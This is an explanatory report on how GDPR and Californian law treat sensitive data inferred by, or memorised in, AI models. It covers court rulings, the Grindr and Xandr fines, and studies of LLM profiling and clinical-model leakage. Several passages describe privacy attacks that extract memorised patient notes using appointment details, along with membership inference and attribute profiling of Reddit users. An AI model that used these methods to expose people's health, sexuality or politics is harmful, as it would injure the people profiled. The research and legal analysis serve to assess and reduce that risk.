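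Developers have traditionally made such inferences with a classifier, a model that sorts examples into categories. They start with people whose attribute they know, turn other information about those people into numbers, and adjust the model until its predictions match the known answers. Then they run it on people whose attribute they don't know. *Hidden Signals in Language* (Agarwalla and Sayer, 2026) did this with Reddit comments from users tagged with traits such as gender and country of origin. Even simple classifiers often beat a naive guess, although the results varied with the topic and the attribute. If the attribute is a special category, the labelled examples are special category data too, so a developer needs an Article 9 exception before inferring anything.

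A large language model needs no labelled examples to infer personal facts from ordinary text, because it has already learned the relevant associations from its training text. Anyone who can paste text into a chatbot can now attempt such inferences. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone complaining online about waiting to make a "hook turn" on the way to work. OpenAI's GPT-4 deduced that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers use that unusual manoeuvre.

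### Facebook likes and chest X-rays

*Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (2013), by Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel, was an early demonstration that sensitive traits can be predicted from Facebook likes. The study used the likes, profile details and survey answers of about 58,000 American volunteers. A later review, *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability*, describes how the researchers compressed a table of some 55,000 likes into 100 components and predicted each trait from those. According to a talk abstract from the Data Science Lab, the model distinguished gay from heterosexual men in 88% of cases, African Americans from white Americans in 95%, and Democrats from Republicans in 85%. Few of the gay users had liked anything explicitly related to being gay.

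The 88% figure is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen gay man a higher score than a randomly chosen heterosexual man. Suppose a model of that quality catches 80% of gay men and wrongly flags 20% of heterosexual men. Among 1,000 men, 50 of them gay, it would flag 40 gay men and 190 heterosexual men, so more than four in five of its flags would be wrong. Such errors might not matter to an advertiser, but they would be serious for a man wrongly flagged in a country that prosecutes homosexuality.

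In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays, CT scans, mammograms and other images. Radiologists generally believed this to be almost impossible. On a ranking measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the models scored 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT and 0.81 for mammograms, all on images from collections they had not trained on.

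The team then looked for an explanation. Body mass index alone scored 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and build reached 0.65 at most. Removing information about bone density made little difference. The models still worked on images filtered until no anatomy was discernible, and they usually worked almost as well on one ninth of an image as on the whole. The researchers never found the cause. If a hospital deletes the race column from a dataset of X-rays, a model can therefore still infer race from the images.

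This may not hold for every kind of scan. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* describes models trained on heart ultrasound videos. The models could predict age and sex across institutions, but their predictions of race were less accurate and transferred poorly. The paper concludes that the models were using other characteristics that differed between the racial groups in the data.

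### Profiling people from their posts

Staab and colleagues ran the first broad test of whether language models can infer personal attributes from ordinary text. They took 520 Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments and labelled eight attributes by hand: age, sex, education, occupation, relationship status, location, place of birth and income. GPT-4's first guess matched the label 85.5% of the time, and one of its top three guesses matched 95.2% of the time. Accuracy was highest for sex (97.8%) and lowest for income (62.5%). The researchers estimated that the models cost a hundredth as much as human labellers and worked 240 times faster.

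Careful readers had inferred the labels from the profiles, and the users had not confirmed them, so the scores measure agreement with those readers. The results are still worrying, because few people expect anyone to search their old comments for personal details. Anonymisation gave only limited protection. After a commercial tool had removed every place name it detected, GPT-4 still got the location right about 55% of the time, down from 86%, by using slang and other clues.

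Later researchers have mainly made profiling more automatic. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) introduced AutoProfiler, a group of AI agents that collects a pseudonymous account's activity and infers attributes from it. In *GraphProfiler*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) compared AutoProfiler, Staab's direct prompt and their own method, which records the post behind each clue. On invented user histories, all three scored between 86.7% and 88.7%. On real Reddit histories, with only age and sex to infer, the direct prompt scored 92.1% and GraphProfiler 84.6%. AutoProfiler scored 57.0%, largely because it failed to finish the longest histories. Every method ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so these figures may well understate what the models of December 2026 can do.

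Khan and colleagues also found that the clues were concentrated in a small share of comments. GraphProfiler typically cited about 3% of a Reddit user's comments as evidence, and a model given only those comments still inferred the attribute 51.9% of the time, compared with 7.5% for the same number of random comments. A developer could in theory remove the cited comments and keep the rest, but would first have to profile the user to find them.

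None of the eight attributes in Staab's test is a special category under the GDPR. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested one that is, political opinion, in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*. They asked GPT-4o whether American users were Republicans or Democrats. On their scale, random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect result scores 1. GPT-4o averaged 0.61 when given what a Reddit user had written in a single non-political forum. When the researchers pooled its most confident answers about each user, the score rose to 0.80. The pooled score for users of the site Debate.org was 0.69. Useful clues included mentions of Taylor Swift and Tesla. *What Your Posts Reveal* (2026), a benchmark of 28 attributes that models might infer from social media, includes immigration status, which is sensitive under Californian law.

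Chatbots also store information about their users. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,050 entries that ChatGPT had saved to its memory about 80 people, who obtained their data under the GDPR and donated it. ChatGPT saved 96% of the entries without an explicit request. About 7% contained special category data, most often about health, and 54% of the participants had at least one such entry, although OpenAI's policy is not to save sensitive facts unless the user asks. These figures are approximate, because GPT-4o classified the entries and agreed with human annotators only 74% of the time. Most entries restated what the user had said.

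### The partner's name: *OT*

The Court of Justice of the European Union first ruled squarely on indirect disclosure in August 2022, in *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija*, which lawyers call *OT* after the anonymised applicant. A Lithuanian anti-corruption law required people receiving public funds to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published the declarations online. The declarations included information about the person's "spouse, cohabitee or partner", according to Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference*. The applicant had not filed a declaration and challenged the resulting sanction.

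The Court held that publishing the name of a person's partner in a declaration was "liable to disclose indirectly the sexual orientation of a natural person" (quoted by Pinsent Masons) and therefore counted as processing special category data. The declaration did not state anyone's sexual orientation, but a reader can infer it from, for example, seeing that a man's partner is called Tomas.

Bird & Bird's *What is in a name* points out that the Court could have read "concerning" narrowly, since a name does not itself concern anybody's sexual orientation. According to Wiggin, the Court rejected this reading because it would have protected some kinds of sensitive data less than others. The Court later applied the same approach to health data in *Lindenapotheke*.

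The ruling covers heterosexual people too, because Article 9 protects everyone's sexual orientation. An employer's staff records often name a spouse as an emergency contact. If the employer wants to train a model on those records, the contact column is probably special category data for nearly every employee who named a partner. The simplest solution is to drop the column, which few models would need.

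### Browsing histories and mixed data: *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*

In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21, July 2023), the Court applied this reasoning to large-scale tracking. Many websites and apps contain Facebook tools that report visits back to Meta. In 2019 Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, prohibited Meta from combining these reports with people's Facebook accounts without their consent. Meta sued, and a German court asked the CJEU whether the data fell under Article 9.

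The CJEU held that when Meta collects a person's visit to a gay dating site or a political party's site and links it to an account, the GDPR's ban on processing sensitive data applies if the data allows a sensitive fact to be revealed. It does not matter whether the fact is correct or whether Meta was trying to learn it. The CJEU left it to the German court to decide whether Meta's data allowed such facts to be revealed.

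The Court also set a rule for mixed data. When a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them at the time of collection, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the ban unless an exception applies. If a software company exports two million support conversations to train a chatbot, and one customer explains that chemotherapy has delayed her payment, the company cannot defend the export by arguing that the other conversations contain nothing sensitive. It has a better argument if it can filter the conversations as it collects them, because the rule applies to data that cannot be separated at that point.

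### Surnames, postcodes and photographs

Read literally, these two judgments would make much ordinary data sensitive. Many surnames suggest an ethnic origin, some postcodes have a dominant religion, and a photograph may show skin colour, a headscarf or a hearing aid. If all of this were special category data, a business would need an Article 9 exception to keep a list of its customers' names and addresses.

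One way to avoid that result is to require an intention to infer sensitive facts. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) came close to this in its 2020 guidelines on video surveillance. They state that footage of someone with glasses or a wheelchair is not in itself special category data, but that Article 9 applies if a controller processes the footage to deduce such data. Paul Quinn and Gianclaudio Malgieri, in *The Difficulty of Defining Sensitive Data* (2021), likewise favour a definition based mainly on the controller's purpose, with context as a fallback. This approach is easy to apply. Under it, the plumber can keep the customer list, but Article 9 applies to a company that runs the same list through software to guess ethnicity.

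But it is hard to reconcile with *Meta*, in which the Court said that the controller's aim is irrelevant. The Court's position also makes sense, because people can be harmed whatever the controller's aim. If a hacker publishes a list of visitors to a gay dating site, the visitors suffer whether the company compiled the list to learn their orientation or only to count clicks. Similarly, a machine learning model may learn to use people's religion even if its developer has no interest in religion.

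The strength of the inference is a more promising limit. In *OT*, the record named two people and stated that they were partners, so little guesswork was needed. A surname alone is much weaker evidence, since people marry, adopt children and change their names. In its July 2026 doping ruling, the CJEU held that the name of a banned substance generally does not reveal an athlete's health, which also suggests that a remote possibility of inferring a sensitive fact is not enough. On this view, Article 9 does not cover an ordinary address list but may cover a file that combines surname, birthplace, first language and photograph, whatever the developer's purpose.

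A company's intention still matters as evidence of what its data reveal, because a company that sells ethnicity predictions would struggle to claim that its data reveal nothing about ethnicity. From 2017 the Austrian postal service used an algorithm to estimate people's likely party preferences from social and demographic data. Austrian courts treated the estimates as special category data even though they were statistical guesses.

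A leaked draft of the Digital Omnibus would have limited most special categories to data that directly reveal the listed fact. This would have undone *OT* and removed the uncertainty about how strong a deduction must be. The European Commission dropped the idea before it published the proposal in November 2025.

### The Grindr cases

The clearest example of enforcement over inferred data comes from Norway, which applies the GDPR although it is not an EU member. Grindr is a dating app for gay, bisexual, transgender and queer people. In January 2020 the Norwegian Consumer Council, with help from the privacy group noyb, filed complaints against Grindr and five advertising technology companies. Grindr had been passing the five companies data about its users. This data included IP addresses and advertising IDs, which are numbers that let companies recognise the same phone in different apps, according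 to the Norwegian Data Protection Authority's *Administrative Fine Against Grindr LLC* (2021).

These data showed which app a person was using but did not state the person's orientation. According to the EDPB's *Norwegian DPA imposes fine against Grindr LLC*, the authority considered that being a Grindr user "strongly indicates that they belong to a sexual minority". It fined the company 65 million kroner (about €6.5 million) for sharing the data without valid consent. An appeals board and a district court upheld the fine. The Borgarting Court of Appeal also upheld it in October 2025, ruling that sharing the app's identifier was enough to disclose sexual orientation, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Borgarting Court of Appeal upheld NOK 65 million fine against Grindr*. The fine became final when Grindr did not appeal further, according to CMS.

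The authority then fined one of the recipients, Xandr, an advertising company that now belongs to Microsoft. Its decision of 2 October 2026 orders Xandr to pay 92 million kroner (about €8.5 million). In *Norway fined a Microsoft subsidiary $9.6 million*, Chen (2026) calls this a record penalty and reports that Xandr had three weeks to appeal.

Xandr ran real-time bidding, the automated auctions that sell advertising space while an app is loading. In each auction it received at least an advertising ID, an IP address and the fact that the person was using Grindr. According to the EDPB's *Norwegian DPA fines Xandr EUR 8 600 000 for unlawful processing* (2026), the Norwegian data protection authority held that these were data concerning sexual orientation and that Xandr and Grindr were jointly responsible for them. Xandr had relied on the consent that Grindr collected, which was invalid. The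 authority held that each company must check for itself that consent is valid and covers its own processing.

Drawing on the full text of the decision, Rijo (2026) reports in *Xandr deleted Grindr records mid-probe, Norway's NOK 92m decision shows* that Xandr deleted documentation about its processing of Grindr data when it knew it was under investigation. The authority based the maximum fine on Xandr's own revenue, which set the limit at €20 million. If it had used Microsoft's revenue, the limit would have been in the billions.

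The decision matters to machine learning developers because auction logs are a natural source of training data for models that predict who will click on an advertisement. These logs contain numbers and app names, with no column for sexual orientation. Under the Norwegian reasoning, the rows from Grindr are still special category data, and a developer that buys them cannot use the seller's assurance that users consented as a defence if the consent was invalid. The same reasoning would presumably cover an app for people with diabetes or for members of a church. It would not easily extend to a weather app, because the authority and the courts relied on what using Grindr indicates about a person.

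Grindr also agreed in September 2026, without admitting wrongdoing, to pay £26 million to settle a British claim by 12,000 users, according to PPC Land's *Grindr pays £26m to settle UK claim over alleged HIV data sharing* (2026). That claim is less relevant to inference because the users alleged, among other things, that the app had shared their actual HIV status.

### California's purpose test

The CCPA treats inferences as personal information when they are used to build a profile of someone. In March 2022, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, concluded in a formal opinion that consumers can demand to see inferences a business has generated internally, if the business drew them from information of a kind listed in the statute and used them to build a profile. The business may withhold trade secrets, such as its algorithm, but must normally disclose the inferences. Courts give such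 opinions weight but do not have to follow them.

According to the opinion, it does not matter whether the business obtained the underlying information from the consumer, a broker or a public source. This partly closes a gap in the rules on publicly available information. A company that copies the cyclist's public posts may owe her nothing under the CCPA, but if it uses them to build a profile that marks her as probably having multiple sclerosis, she can ask to see that conclusion. By contrast, the opinion describes a business that infers a customer's full postal code to deliver a parcel and does not use it for a profile.

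The right to limit the use of sensitive personal information also depends on purpose. Under section 1798.121(d) of the Civil Code, it does not apply to information that a business collects or processes "without the purpose of inferring characteristics about a consumer". That information still counts as personal information under the rest of the CCPA. Suppose a photo storage company trains an image compression tool on its customers' pictures, some of which show people at prayer. The company isn't trying to learn anyone's religion, so customers probably cannot use the right to stop the training. They could use it if the company used the pictures to sort customers by faith for advertisers.

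Developers of general language models can argue that they want their models to learn how people write, not the characteristics of any particular consumer. This argument is persuasive for ordinary pretraining on anonymous text. It is weaker when a provider trains on its users' conversations to personalise answers, because the provider then wants the system to learn what those users are like.

The same facts can therefore lead to different results under the two laws. If a Californian user's Grindr data had reached Xandr, the company could have argued that it only ran an auction and did not analyse or try to infer anyone's sexual orientation. The Norwegian authority did not have to consider what Xandr was trying to learn.

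### Solove's critique

Daniel Solove, an American privacy scholar, argues in *Data Is What Data Does* (2024) that inference has made lists of sensitive data unworkable. Companies can deduce what they may not collect if a list leaves out inferred data, but including it makes nearly all data sensitive, because so much can be deduced from so little. Solove also considers the lists arbitrary and argues that lawmakers should regulate according to the harm and risk of using data, since a religious affiliation can be harmless and a home address deadly, depending on the setting. German and Austrian lawmakers held a similar view before the EU overruled them in 1995.

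The experiments only partly support Solove's premise that almost any item of personal data is revealing. Facebook likes and chest X-rays revealed sensitive traits that nobody would have guessed at, but Lee and colleagues got weak results from a user's comments in a single forum, and Khan and colleagues found most of their clues in a few posts. The results better support the claim that almost any large collection of data about a person is revealing. That concern still applies to developers of AI models, who mostly work with large collections.

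Defenders of lists reply that lists draw clear lines in advance. A hospital administrator can quickly learn that a diagnosis needs special handling, but would need far longer to predict every harm a spreadsheet might cause. Lists also take account of harm. Paul Ohm surveyed dozens of laws in *Sensitive Information* (2015) and concluded that the protected categories are linked to harms that individuals suffer. He recommended adding more categories, most importantly location. When a legislature lists health data, it judges the risk once, so regulators do not have to prove it in every case.

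Because of that advantage, the authority in the Xandr case did not need to find a Norwegian who had lost a job or a family because of an advertising auction. Such a person would be hard to find, since victims seldom learn which company's data exposed them. Even without that burden, the case took nearly seven years. The list was the reason Xandr needed explicit consent, and it made the violation more serious. The authority could have found a violation without it, because Xandr also lacked an ordinary legal basis under Article 6.

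Solove's objection is stronger when the inference is uncertain. A retailer has no clear line for deciding whether gluten-free biscuits reveal an illness, and neither does a developer for deciding what a file of surnames reveals. But a rule based on harm would give developers of general-purpose models little more certainty, because it depends on how people will use the data. A company that trains a model for millions of customers does not know, when it assembles the dataset, whether they will ask the model to correct a cover letter or to guess which of their colleagues is gay.

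## Why training on sensitive data carries greater risk

Lawmakers single out sensitive data mainly because disclosing them can do lasting harm and because people use them to discriminate. Two further reasons are that people cannot change many of these attributes, and that a trained model can spread a fact, or act on it, on a large scale. The concern about discrimination is largely specific to sensitive data, while the others apply to all personal data to some degree.

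### Four reasons for stricter handling

A bank can replace a stolen card number within days, but the disclosure of an applicant's HIV status to an employer can't be undone. Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) tested a medical model for leaks in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*. They chose six conditions whose disclosure can lead to stigma, legal trouble, lost work or violence: depression, anxiety, bipolar disorder, post-traumatic stress disorder, abortion and HIV. Disclosing ordinary data, such as a home address, can also do lasting harm, but mostly in unusual circumstances, while disclosing an HIV diagnosis puts almost anyone at some risk.

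Discrimination is more closely tied to the lists of sensitive data, because fear of it shaped the European list from the start. But sex and age are common grounds of discrimination and aren't special categories, while California's list includes passwords, which aren't a ground of discrimination. Discrimination also doesn't require a leak. If a company trains a hiring model on past decisions in which managers rejected disabled applicants, the model may give new disabled applicants low scores without revealing anyone's diagnosis.

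People cannot change their genome or ethnic origin, and few can get rid of a chronic illness. This permanence mainly makes the other harms worse, because the victim cannot start afresh. It is a poor guide to which data the laws list as sensitive, because people do change their religion, union and politics, and a date of birth is permanent but is not a special category.

A company can offer one model to millions of people, so any personal data the model reveals can spread much further than a receptionist's gossip about a patient. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (July 2026) warn that a model may reproduce memorised data and may infer new facts about one person using data about others. A model can reveal a phone number as easily as a diagnosis, but revealing the diagnosis usually does more harm.

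### How models memorise

*An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) uses tuberculosis to show how memorising differs from learning. A good medical model should flag possible tuberculosis in a 36-year-old with a cough and weight loss, but not in one with high blood pressure and knee pain merely because that patient's record in the training data mentioned the disease.

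Repetition increases memorisation because each time a passage appears, training adjusts the model's parameters to predict it better. Larger models memorise more because their extra parameters can store details that help to predict only a single example.

A model can predict "no chest pain" from thousands of similar notes, but it can predict an unusual surname next to an unusual disease only by memorizing that pairing. But a detail that appears once may leave almost no trace. The model that Tonekaboni's team tested produced rare medical codes less often than they occurred in its training data. The risk is probably greatest for facts that are rare in the population but repeated many times in one person's records. Medical notes contain many such facts because doctors often copy text from one visit's note into the next.

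Nicholas Carlini and colleagues gave the best-known early demonstration of memorisation in 2021, when they recovered passages of training text from the language model GPT-2. Researchers still use the same basic method: they generate text with a model and search the training data for exact matches. This can overstate the harm, because some matches are boilerplate, and it can also miss harm, because a model may reveal that someone has HIV by listing their medicines in new words. Some newer studies therefore also test a model on people whose records were in the training data and on similar people whose records were not. If the model does equally well on both groups, it is relying on general knowledge.

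### A model trained on clinical notes

Ronaghi's team further trained Qwen3.5-9B, an openly available language model, on 378,035 notes about 26,948 patients of American family doctors. The notes still contained names. Every patient had at least one of the six sensitive diagnoses, because the researchers wanted to study the people whom disclosure would harm most.

They then tested what the model would reveal to people who already knew different amounts about a patient. Someone who knew only public facts, such as age, occupation and marital status, learned very little. On average, 4.8% of each generated note copied the patient's real notes word for word. The model's disclosures of diagnoses scored 0.53 on average, where 0.5 is chance.

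The model revealed much more when the person asking knew the details of the patient's last appointment, which a relative might find on a reminder. It then reproduced some of the patient's real text in 95.9% of attempts, and those attempts drew on an average of 2.8 different notes. The average score for diagnoses rose to 0.74, with 0.91 for abortion and 0.82 for HIV. When the model disclosed either of these, it was right at least 98% of the time.

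That last figure would probably be lower in ordinary use, because about half of the patients in each test had the condition, whereas HIV is rare among patients generally. The scores are also based only on generated notes that mentioned the condition, which was about a third of the notes for abortion and HIV.

Even so, training on the patients' notes caused much of the leakage. For each diagnosis, the researchers compared patients from the training data with others of similar age, sex and number of notes. Given only public facts, the model did no better on the patients it had trained on than on the others. Given appointment details, its average score was 0.22 higher for the patients it had trained on, and for HIV the gap was 0.32.

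The team also found that counting copied words overstates the problem. About 36% of the memorised text was standard wording, such as lists of symptoms the patient did not have, and 45% of the memorised passages appeared in more than one patient's notes. But of the passages that were both revealing and specific to one patient, 37.5% appeared in several of that patient's notes, which fits the idea that copying text from one visit's notes to the next encourages memorisation.

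Ronaghi and colleagues present their results as evidence that such leaks can happen, not as an estimate of how common they are. They tested one model, which had not had the further training that developers give a chatbot before release. Removing names from the notes first might have reduced the leakage, though a patient's job, town and medical history can still identify them.

### Membership inference

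Membership inference tests whether a particular record was in a model's training data. It works because models tend to assign slightly higher probabilities to text they were trained on than to similar new text. The tester normally needs to have the record already, so a positive result reveals only that the developer trained on it.

Finding out that someone appears in a general language model's training data usually matters little, because being in a crawl of the web reveals little about a person. It matters far more when everyone in the dataset has something in common. Suppose a hospital trains a model only on data from patients with multiple sclerosis, and an insurer holds the cyclist's blood test results from an ordinary check-up. If the insurer can show that those results were in the training data, it learns that she has multiple sclerosis, even if the results show nothing unusual and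 the model never mentions her. Under the CJEU's reasoning in *Lindenapotheke*, the fact that she was in the dataset would presumably be health data. As Tonekaboni and colleagues point out, membership can also reveal where someone received treatment.

The researchers' own attempt at membership inference failed. They tested EHRMamba2, a model they trained on MIMIC-IV, a public collection of hospital records without names. The records consist of codes for diagnoses, drugs and tests instead of free text. Using 10,000 samples, they compared how well the model predicted records from inside and outside its training data. The difference was not statistically significant, although they gave the model long stretches of each record.

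### Typical records and unusual ones

The same study suggests that a typical patient in such a dataset faces little risk. With only demographic facts, the model's predictions of infectious disease, substance abuse and mental illness scored between 0.55 and 0.62, and none passed the researchers' 30% confidence threshold. With the first 50 codes of a patient's record, the scores rose to between 0.72 and 0.75, but much of the increase may reflect sound medical reasoning. In one case the model suggested HIV after a test showed a very low count of certain immune cells, as a doctor might.

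Other predictions were harder to explain. The model gave a 48-year-old a 31% chance of alcohol abuse, though it had little information about the patient beyond a history of falls. To investigate such cases, the researchers changed the patient's age and ran the model again. If a small change makes the prediction disappear, that suggests the model has memorized an individual's data. In the two examples they show, the prediction was similar at nearby ages, which suggests the model learned a general pattern.

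The two clinical studies are consistent. Ronaghi's team trained a model on identifiable, highly repetitive free text, and it still leaked information at a rate close to chance when the person querying it knew only public facts. We can't infer much from either study about a forum post that appears once among billions of others in a general language model's training data, though the risk there is probably even lower.

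A low average risk can hide people who are much more exposed. Tonekaboni's team singled out patients with a diagnosis that appears only once in the data, and those over 85, who make up about 5% of it. If a model memorises such a patient's data, an outsider can more easily identify them. European regulators do not judge a model by its average risk, so these patients also matter legally.

### Hamburg's answer: models contain no personal data

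If a trained model contains personal data, the GDPR applies to anyone who stores, sells or downloads the model. They need an Article 9 exception for any special category data in it, and people could also ask them to delete data from it. If the model contains no personal data, the GDPR covers only the training data and the finished system's inputs and outputs.

In July 2024 a German state authority, the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information, argued in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* that language models do not contain personal data. These models break text into fragments called tokens, so the name Mia Müller becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". None of these tokens is about a particular person, and the model stores only numbers that reflect how likely one token is to follow others. The commissioner contrasted this with what the CJEU has treated as personal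 data, such as IP addresses and exam answers, which all point to a particular person.

This argument would also imply that a patient file on a hard disk isn't personal data, since the disk holds only magnetised spots, none of which is about anybody. But such a file is personal data. The commissioner anticipated a similar comparison with encryption, and replied that a key restores an encrypted text completely, whereas nothing can restore a model's whole training set. But the GDPR protects individuals, and a model that reveals one woman's abortion harms her even if the rest of the training set can't be recovered.

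Hamburg's other argument was stronger. Under the CJEU's case law, data are personal only if someone could identify the person by lawful means and without disproportionate effort. The commissioner thought that extracting training data took too much expertise and money to meet that test, and might be a crime in Germany. An extractor would also need the original training data to tell memorized text from invented text. The 2026 clinical results weaken this argument, because the facts on an appointment reminder were enough to extract real notes. A reader still couldn't be sure which parts of such a note were true, but that uncertainty might not matter to a suspicious husband.

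In Hamburg's view, a company can store a language model without regard to data protection law, and people can exercise their rights only over the system's inputs and outputs. Training on personal data must still comply with the GDPR, but a developer's violations do not make it unlawful for others to use the model.

Denmark's authority had taken a similar view of AI models in 2023. The Swiss law firm VISCHER proposed a middle position in *Language models with and without personal data* (2024), where the answer depends on who writes the prompts and who can see the output. Germany's federal commissioner, the BfDI (2025), has since stated that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data word for word.

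### The EDPB's test for anonymity

At the Irish authority's request, the EDPB concluded in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (December 2024) that national authorities must assess case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. Models designed to provide personal data, such as one that imitates a particular person's voice, are never anonymous. In other models, personal data may remain "absorbed" in the parameters.

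A model is anonymous only if, for every person whose data went into it, there is an insignificant risk that someone will extract personal data directly from the model or obtain them, deliberately or by accident, by querying it. A hospital's model that revealed one patient's HIV status would therefore not be anonymous, even if the average risk across patients were low. When authorities assess these risks, they must consider every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. A model that anyone can download needs to be more resistant to attack than one that only a few employees can use.

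The developer has to provide evidence that it complies with the law. Authorities can ask how it chose its sources, what personal data it filtered out, and whether it used techniques such as differential privacy, which limits the influence of any one record. They can also ask for the results of tests, including tests for membership inference, though passing them only establishes that the model resists the attacks that were tried. If the documents do not show that the developer took effective measures, an authority may find that the developer has failed to demonstrate compliance.

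The opinion refers to the anonymity criteria that European regulators published in 2014. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) would update those criteria. Consultation on the draft closed on 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). Under the draft, the same data can be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another that has the means to identify people.

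The draft also suggests asking whether a conclusion about someone would still follow if that person's records had been missing from the original data. This test helps separate memorisation from inference that any well-informed model can make. For example, a model might conclude from the cyclist's infusions and trouble with heat that she has multiple sclerosis. If it would reach the same conclusion without having trained on her posts, it is applying general knowledge. In that case, the conclusion does not make the model her personal data, although the conclusion itself is still health data about her.

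### When a developer trained the model unlawfully

According to Opinion 28/2024, if a developer had no legal basis for using personal data in training, authorities can fine it, restrict its processing or order it to erase the unlawfully used data. If that isn't possible, they can order it to erase the whole dataset or even the model, provided this is proportionate. They may consider whether retraining would solve the problem.

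If a developer broke the law in training a model, the consequences for later use depend on whether the model still contains personal data. If it does and the same developer uses it, the authority decides case by case how far the violation affects that use. For example, a developer that relies on legitimate interest must take the violation into account when it weighs its interests against those of the people in the data.

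Before another company uses such a model, it must make an appropriate check that the developer did not build it unlawfully. It should examine where the data came from and whether a court or authority has found a violation, and it should check more thoroughly when the risks are greater. A clinic that buys a diagnostic model therefore can't assume, as Hamburg's paper would allow, that the developer's violations are the developer's concern alone.

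The EDPB agrees with Hamburg that if a model is truly anonymous, unlawful training does not make later use of it unlawful, although authorities can still penalise the developer for the training. This position gives developers a strong reason to claim that their models are anonymous, which makes the quality of the evidence for anonymity more important.

The EDPB's opinion covers violations of the GDPR's ordinary rules on legal basis and expressly does not analyse the special categories of personal data. Its reasoning would presumably also apply to a developer that trained on medical records without an Article 9 exception, but the EDPB did not decide this.

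### AB 1008

California addressed the same question by statute. AB 1008, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2024, lists formats in which personal information can exist. They include paper, video and "abstract digital formats", such as encrypted files and AI systems "capable of outputting personal information".

An earlier draft had gone further by naming the parameters themselves, "the model weights of artificial neural networks", according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. Mondaq's *California Legislature Clarifies Privacy Obligations for AI Models* reports that the bill's author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, compared language models to data compression. By that reasoning, a company should not escape the CCPA by storing customer records in a model instead of a compressed file. In a letter published by the trade association CCIA (2024), an industry coalition asked the governor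 to veto the bill, calling its reference to AI systems "inaccurate and misleading" and complaining that the bill did not define them.

Lawyers disagree about how much the final wording covers. The law firm McDermott, in *California Amends Key CCPA Definitions*, takes it to mean that AI systems can contain personal information. Francis, Do and Gray, in *Do LLMs Contain Personal Information?*, are more cautious because a "system" includes the interface and filters around a model. They also cite an August 2024 legislative analysis that focuses on output and suggests a company could comply with a deletion request by filtering what the system produces, leaving the person out of the training data, or changing the model so that it no longer outputs the information.

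If someone asks a company to delete their data and the law applies only to a model's output, a filter may be enough. If the model itself contains personal information, the company may have to alter or retrain it. Francis and colleagues also note that a filter has a drawback, since the company must keep the person's information to recognise and block it.

AB 1008 keeps the exclusion for people's own public posts, so it probably does not help the cyclist if a model memorises the diagnosis she posted on a forum. If a model memorises the diagnosis from her private conversation with a chatbot, she can ask the provider to delete it, and the provider would struggle to argue that a model cannot hold personal information.

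## When the GDPR allows training on sensitive data

A developer that wants to train a model on special category data needs both a legal basis under Article 6 of the GDPR, as for any personal data, and one of the ten exceptions in Article 9(2). For most private companies, the only realistic exception is explicit consent, which rarely works unless the developer can ask the people concerned. Researchers have more options, but usually only where EU or national law provides them.

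### A legal basis and an exception

Article 6(1) lists six legal bases for processing personal data: consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, somebody's vital interests, a task in the public interest, and legitimate interest. Commercial developers often prefer legitimate interest because it doesn't require consent. The developer must have a genuine interest, the processing must be necessary for it, and the interests of the people in the data must not outweigh it.

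Article 9(2) has no exception for legitimate interest. Suppose the maker of a diary app wants to train a writing assistant on its users' entries, many of which mention depression. Even if the company passed every part of the legitimate interest test, the training would still be illegal unless an Article 9(2) exception applied. Article 9(2) has no general exception for contracts either, so the company can't make the training legal by writing it into its terms of service.

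The CJEU ruled in December 2023 that processing sensitive data under an exception also requires a legal basis (*ZQ v Medizinischer Dienst*, C-667/21). According to datenrecht.ch, a Swiss website on data law, a German medical service had assessed whether a member of its own IT department was fit for work. He sued for damages, arguing that a different medical service should have assessed him so that his colleagues could not see his health data.

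The Court held that the health care exception in Article 9(2)(h) can apply even when the medical service is also the person's employer, but that the service also needs a legal basis under Article 6. The Court's answer mentions only the health care exception, but according to datenrecht.ch it must be understood as a general rule. The reasoning supports that view. According to activeMind.legal, the Court treated Article 9(2) as spelling out, for sensitive data, duties that already exist under Articles 5 and 6.

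Explicit consent can serve as both the legal basis and the exception. A developer who relies on another exception has to find a matching legal basis, for instance by combining legitimate interest with the exception for data that people have made public.

### Explicit consent

Under Article 4(11), consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. For special categories of data, Article 9(2)(a) also requires consent to be explicit and given for "one or more specified purposes". Ticking a box beside the words "I agree that this company may use my messages about my health to train its chatbot" could meet that standard. Accepting a clause about "improving our services" could not, because a reader would not learn from it that the company trains models.

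Consent is free only if people can refuse without losing something they need. Under Article 7(4), consent is suspect when a company makes a service conditional on it but doesn't need the data to provide that service. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026) apply this to research. They warn against relying on consent where there may be an imbalance of power, as with prisoners, pupils and unemployed people. Under the guidelines, compensation for lost working hours normally leaves consent valid, but a payment that makes up a significant part of someone's regular income may not. Companies that pay people for recordings or medical histories to use in training face the same difficulty, since the people most willing to sell such data may be those who most need the money.

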